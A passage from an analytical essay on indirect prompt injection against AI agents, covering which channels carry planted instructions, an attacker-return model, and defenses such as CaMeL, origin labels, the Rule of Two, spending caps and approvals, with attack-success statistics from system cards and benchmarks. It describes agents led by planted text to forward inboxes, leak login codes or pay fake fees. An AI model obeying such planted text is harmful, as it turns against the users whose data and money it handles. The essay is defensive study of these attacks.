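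| Shared documents | Anyone who can share a file | Almost nothing | Similarity to the question, or the user's upload | Asks a question or uploads the file | Demonstrations |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone with the address, unless the calendar restricts senders | Almost nothing | The date | Asks about that day | Demonstrations; malicious invitations to people are common |
| Issues and pull requests | Usually anyone with a GitHub account | Nothing | The project's automated workflow | Often nothing | 43 planted attacks, and a probable link to one unauthorized release |
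| Packages and skills | Anyone with a registry account | Nothing | The name, or the marketplace's ranking | Installs it, or lets the agent do so | Criminal campaigns with hundreds of malicious skills |

Someone who runs an agent has to protect every channel it reads, because an attacker needs only one. In the earlier model, an attacker's return is Q × s × e × c × V, minus placement costs and penalties. Most defenses reduce one of those factors or raise one of those costs.

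### Posting prices, defaults and reputation

Charging people to post raises the cost of placement. The clearest evidence comes from hotel reviews, where hotels' motives to fake reviews affected ratings more on the site where anyone could post for free. But charging only works if the attacker bears the cost. Amazon sellers get back most of what they spend on reviews of their own products, and spammers would have used other people's computers to solve the puzzles required to send email. Charging also protects star ratings better than it protects an agent from a single planted instruction.

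Defaults that keep out unsolicited items, such as showing only calendar invitations from known senders, lower s, the chance of selection. The best evidence that defaults matter comes from Office macros, which attackers largely abandoned around the time Microsoft began blocking them by default.

Search and retrieval systems can also lower s by favoring older, better-known or independently confirmed sources. TrustRank removed almost all spam from the top groups of sites in its test. Favoring older sources works best when people discover bad items quickly. A short wait would have kept out the unauthorized Cline release, but checking account age would have helped less on GitHub, where few of the attackers used new accounts. Confirmation by several pages helps only if the pages have separate owners, since one attacker can plant several pages.

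### Extraction and labels of origin

The format in which an agent receives a page affects e, the chance that planted text survives, and often c, the chance that the model complies. Models complied with planted text less often when they received a structured snapshot of the page instead of plain text, and removing HTML comments stopped every attack in the GitHub replay test. Neither measure helps against instructions in visible text.

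Labels that mark text as coming from outsiders are meant to lower c. Written labels do this unreliably, and the winner of the email contest got past Spotlighting. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a label that works inside the model. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Russinovich compared cases in which a model followed a planted instruction with cases in which it resisted one, and found a pattern in those numbers linked to treating text as an instruction. CounterSteer subtracts that pattern from every token that came from a tool, whether or not the text looks suspicious.

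One defense cut the attack success rate on a set of agent tasks from between 10% and 49% to between 0.6% and 7.9% across five open models. Attackers who adapted to the defense still succeeded in 17.5% to 18.8% of attempts on the two models tested most thoroughly, down from about 70%. The defense was weaker when an attacker tried to change a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of a payment, and resisted 13 of 18 such attempts. Only someone who runs the model can install it, because it needs access to the model's internal numbers.

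Any label fails if the software applies it to the wrong text. CounterSteer acts only on text that arrives through a tool, so it misses anything the user types or pastes. This gap matters for at least one recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that it did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that its resistance got worse for text that users paste in themselves. When someone pastes a stranger's email into a chat, the stranger's words get the user's label. A chat program could reduce this problem by letting users mark pasted text as a quotation.

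### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. OpenAI acknowledged the same that month, according to The Decoder. David C advises developers to rely mainly on fixed rules that limit what the system can do, and to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

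David C recommends a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search an employee's files, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule would make an email assistant nearly useless if applied literally, so researchers have looked for ways to divide the work between models with different privileges.

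Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built one such system, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find the Lisbon hotel's invoice and email the total to the finance department. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A first model, which sees the employee's request but none of the emails, writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the total, send it to finance.
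2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the total, it gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the requested value.
3. The software records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against fixed rules. For example, it might require approval before sending anything to an address taken from an outsider's email.

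If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may try to follow it but has no tool for sending mail. The first model never reads the instruction, so its program doesn't change. CaMeL therefore mainly reduces V, since a model that follows the attacker's instructions can do little for them.

With CaMeL, the attacker can still supply a false value. The second model might return the wrong total, and finance would receive it. If the employee had asked the agent to pay the invoice, the attacker could supply a bank account number, and only a rule about payees would stop the payment. CaMeL also can't prevent a misleading summary, because the reading model is supposed to produce summaries.

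On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses. That loss is modest, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing attacks. But the guarantee does depend on how good the rules are, and someone has to write them for every tool. CaMeL is also poorly suited to tasks whose steps depend on what a document says, such as "do whatever this email asks".

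*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs based on one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The last column applies each design to an agent that is comparing hotels and encounters a planted review.

| Pattern | How it works | What the planted review could still do |
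|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, because the model never sees it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading anything | Distort the comparison, but not add a step |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a score | Change the score for its own page |
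| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and the model with tools handles it only as a sealed placeholder | Corrupt the text inside the placeholder |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives, as in CaMeL | Supply a false value, such as a price |
| Context minimization | The software deletes text from the context once the agent no longer needs it | Influence the steps before the deletion |

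The strictest patterns suit narrow jobs. An action selector could cancel a booking on request, but it couldn't say which hotel has the quietest rooms. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current class of language models, so they recommend building agents for particular tasks.

### The Rule of Two and restrictions on sites

In October 2025 Meta published the "Agents Rule of Two", a checklist for developers who can't redesign an agent from scratch. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

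- It reads untrusted text.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions. EchoLeak and the attack through GitHub's connector both depended on all three, so removing any one would have stopped either theft.

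An attacker who isn't trying to steal data can sometimes succeed with only two of the properties. An agent that reads outside mail and private files but can't send anything could still tell an employee to pay the wrong account. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can change code could damage a project without seeing any secrets. The rule works best against data theft, which usually requires all three properties.

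Browser agents are especially hard to keep within the rule. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script can carry instructions, and that a browser agent can click, fill in forms and download files. If the user is logged in to a bank or mailbox, the agent has all three properties as soon as it opens an unfamiliar page.

Browser makers can limit which sites the agent may use during a task. When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, users could choose which sites Claude could access, and the extension blocked some categories, such as financial services. In December 2025, Google described a finer division for Chrome, in which the browser separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type for each task. The component that approves additional sites doesn't read web content, so text on a page can't influence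 it directly.

Such a restriction would have interrupted the Reddit attack on Comet. Summarizing a thread doesn't require opening a mailbox, so the agent could not have fetched the login code. It could still have posted a reply on Reddit, unless the browser had also made the site read-only. The restriction helps less with open-ended jobs, such as comparing hotels, which may require visiting 20 unfamiliar sites. It also helps less when a single large site hosts both private files and strangers' pages.

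### Spending caps and approvals

A spending cap lowers V directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker spends $600 to plant a fake $400 booking fee on a page that 1,000 agents read, and 1% of them pay it.

| Rule | Payments | Amount of each | Attacker's income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | $400 | $4,000 | $3,400 |
| At most $50 per payment | 80 | $50 | $4,000 | $3,400 |
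| At most $50 per task | 10 | $50 | $500 | −$100 |
| Approval for each new payee, which one user in ten gives | 1 | $400 | $400 | −$200 |

The second row assumes that the attacker splits the fee into eight installments, so a cap on each payment has no effect. A cap on the whole task cuts V from $400 to $50 and makes the attack unprofitable, even though the model is just as easy to fool. The attacker could make up for this by reaching more agents, and would break even at 1,200 readings with the same $600 outlay. A low fee, like the $3 developer license in the scam that Zscaler found, also falls below most caps.

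Requiring the user's approval doesn't change V, but it adds another step where the attack can fail. It works only if the request shows the user the details that matter. "Allow payment?" gives little protection, while "Pay $400 to a company you have never paid before?" gives the user a reason to stop.

Developers could also cap things other than spending, such as by limiting an assistant to five emails per task or a coding agent to one repository. These limits are harder to set well than spending caps, since a single email can contain an access key worth more than everything else in the mailbox.

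### Penalties and the price of another attempt

Penalties deter people with something to lose, such as owners of large hotel groups. They have less effect on overseas sellers or people who use disposable accounts.

Even a small penalty per attempt can matter if the attacker has to try many times. David C suggests that developers log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack and the failures could expose it early. How much this helps depends on how many attempts a successful attack takes, a figure some model developers now publish.

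Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, also from 2026, breaks down attack success by the agent's working environment rather than by delivery channel. The safeguards in the table include "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second classifier could also block dangerous actions.

| Environment | Attempts allowed per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success |
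|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attack software | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attack software | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding and graphical-interface tests favor the attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained its coding attack software on the same 40 scenarios it used for testing, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. The browser test is easier for the defender in one respect, because its attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against the safeguards. The lack of successful attacks in that test is good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks written for earlier models, but weaker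 evidence that they would stop an attacker who studies them.

In the newer coding test, the safeguards cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters but protected only two of the 40 scenarios. They would make little difference to an attacker with 200 free attempts. If each attempt used up a $5 account, however, a success would cost about $9 on average without the safeguards and $39 with them. The safeguards and the loss of accounts reinforce each other, but an attacker who can rehearse privately on their own copy of the product avoids most of the expense.

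Repeated attempts also make attacks much more likely to succeed. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, the success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. Fable 5.1's result of 2 of 14 scenarios suggests considerable progress since February, though the scenarios may differ.

Almost all of Fable 5.1's failures in coding happen when a request looks related to hacking and a separate filter hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the newer coding test, the filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to prevent misuse but left users more exposed to these attacks, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

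Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1 without special safeguards, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. At 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for graphical interfaces, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. An agent's developer can therefore lower c a great deal by choosing a different model.

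Such scores quickly become outdated. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but the later system card reports 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The newer attacks probably explain much of the rise.

### Tools for attackers

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are building tools for indirect prompt injection. Such tools would let people without much skill use methods that others developed, as the ready-made code for "Summarize with AI" buttons did for marketers.

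We would learn more from the tools' prices than from their existence. If sellers charged a lot for a text that worked on a current assistant, that would suggest buyers expected to profit and working texts were scarce. A low price could mean either that attacks are easy or that they rarely work. The clearest prices so far are for placement, such as about a dollar for a promotional post. Because placement is so cheap, it is better to raise attackers' costs at the later steps.

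Widely shared tools tend to produce similar texts, so a filter trained on one user's attack may also catch another's.

### How far the comparison with spam holds

Spam still exists, but it has become a manageable nuisance. Filters, authentication and blacklists made most campaigns unprofitable, and recipients deleted what was left. Text planted to mislead agents may not become manageable in the same way.

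Willison (2025) argues that a defense that works 99% of the time is not good enough, because databases would be unsafe to use if protection against SQL injection were only that reliable. How reliable a defense needs to be depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. If 200 planted emails a year reach a company's assistant, a 99% defense lets two through. Two more spam messages would hardly matter, but two leaked access keys could be a disaster. Filters are a reasonable defense against hidden advertising, while fixed limits on the assistant's actions are much safer for protecting keys, payments and private files.

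Agents also lack the protection of a suspicious human reader, which spam filters could always count on. Almost none of the people who received the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails bought anything. An agent, however, can act on a message before its user knows the message exists. Requiring approval for important actions puts a person back into the process, but only at the points the developer has chosen.

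Scale helps both attackers and defenders. One model may serve millions of people, so an email that works on one person's assistant can work on everyone else's, whereas spammers had to persuade each buyer separately. But a company that runs its agents on its own servers can also protect every customer at once, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak. Email authentication took years to spread because thousands of organizations had to adopt it.

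An operator can update all its agents at once, which is a large advantage over email and should shorten the useful life of any attack the operator discovers. However, people who run open models on their own computers may never install a fix, and Fable 5.1's fallback to Opus 4.8 shows that an older model's weaknesses can survive inside a newer product. A quick fix can also be incomplete, as Perplexity's was.

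### What the restrictions cost

People stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. Its user would see a malicious request about once every 500 days, and would probably approve it out of habit. Developers can reduce this problem by having the agent ask only about unusual and costly actions, such as paying a new company. Anthropic's coding tool now uses a classifier by default to block potentially dangerous actions. This interrupts the user less often, but the classifier can make mistakes too.

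Restrictions also prevent useful work. Russinovich compared several defenses and found that those with lower attack success rates than CounterSteer either required retraining the model or reduced its ordinary usefulness by 22% to 89%. A company might accept a large reduction for an agent that handles payroll, but a shopper whose assistant keeps refusing to open shopping sites will switch to a less restrictive one. That gives companies a reason to choose weak defaults, especially when the user bears the loss from an attack.

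Rules based on reputation also put new businesses at a disadvantage, such as a hotel that has no links or reviews yet. Spending caps are fairer to them. If the agent can pay an unknown business up to $50 without approval, a new café or museum can still make a sale, though a new hotel, which would usually charge more, has to wait for the user's consent.

Attackers may also move to another channel, as attackers who used macros moved to other file types. Chu presents a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another layer. This is a result about Chu's model of an agent, not a measurement, but it fits the Gemini flaws, which involved invitations at first and message notifications later.

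Switching channels still takes attackers time, and a limit on actions applies whichever channel the text came through. An agent that needs approval to pay a new company needs it whether the request came from a web page, an email or an invitation. Such limits leave attackers an incentive to lie to the agent instead of giving it commands. If a fake review convinces the agent that a bad hotel is the best in Lisbon, the agent will recommend it, and the user may well approve the payment.
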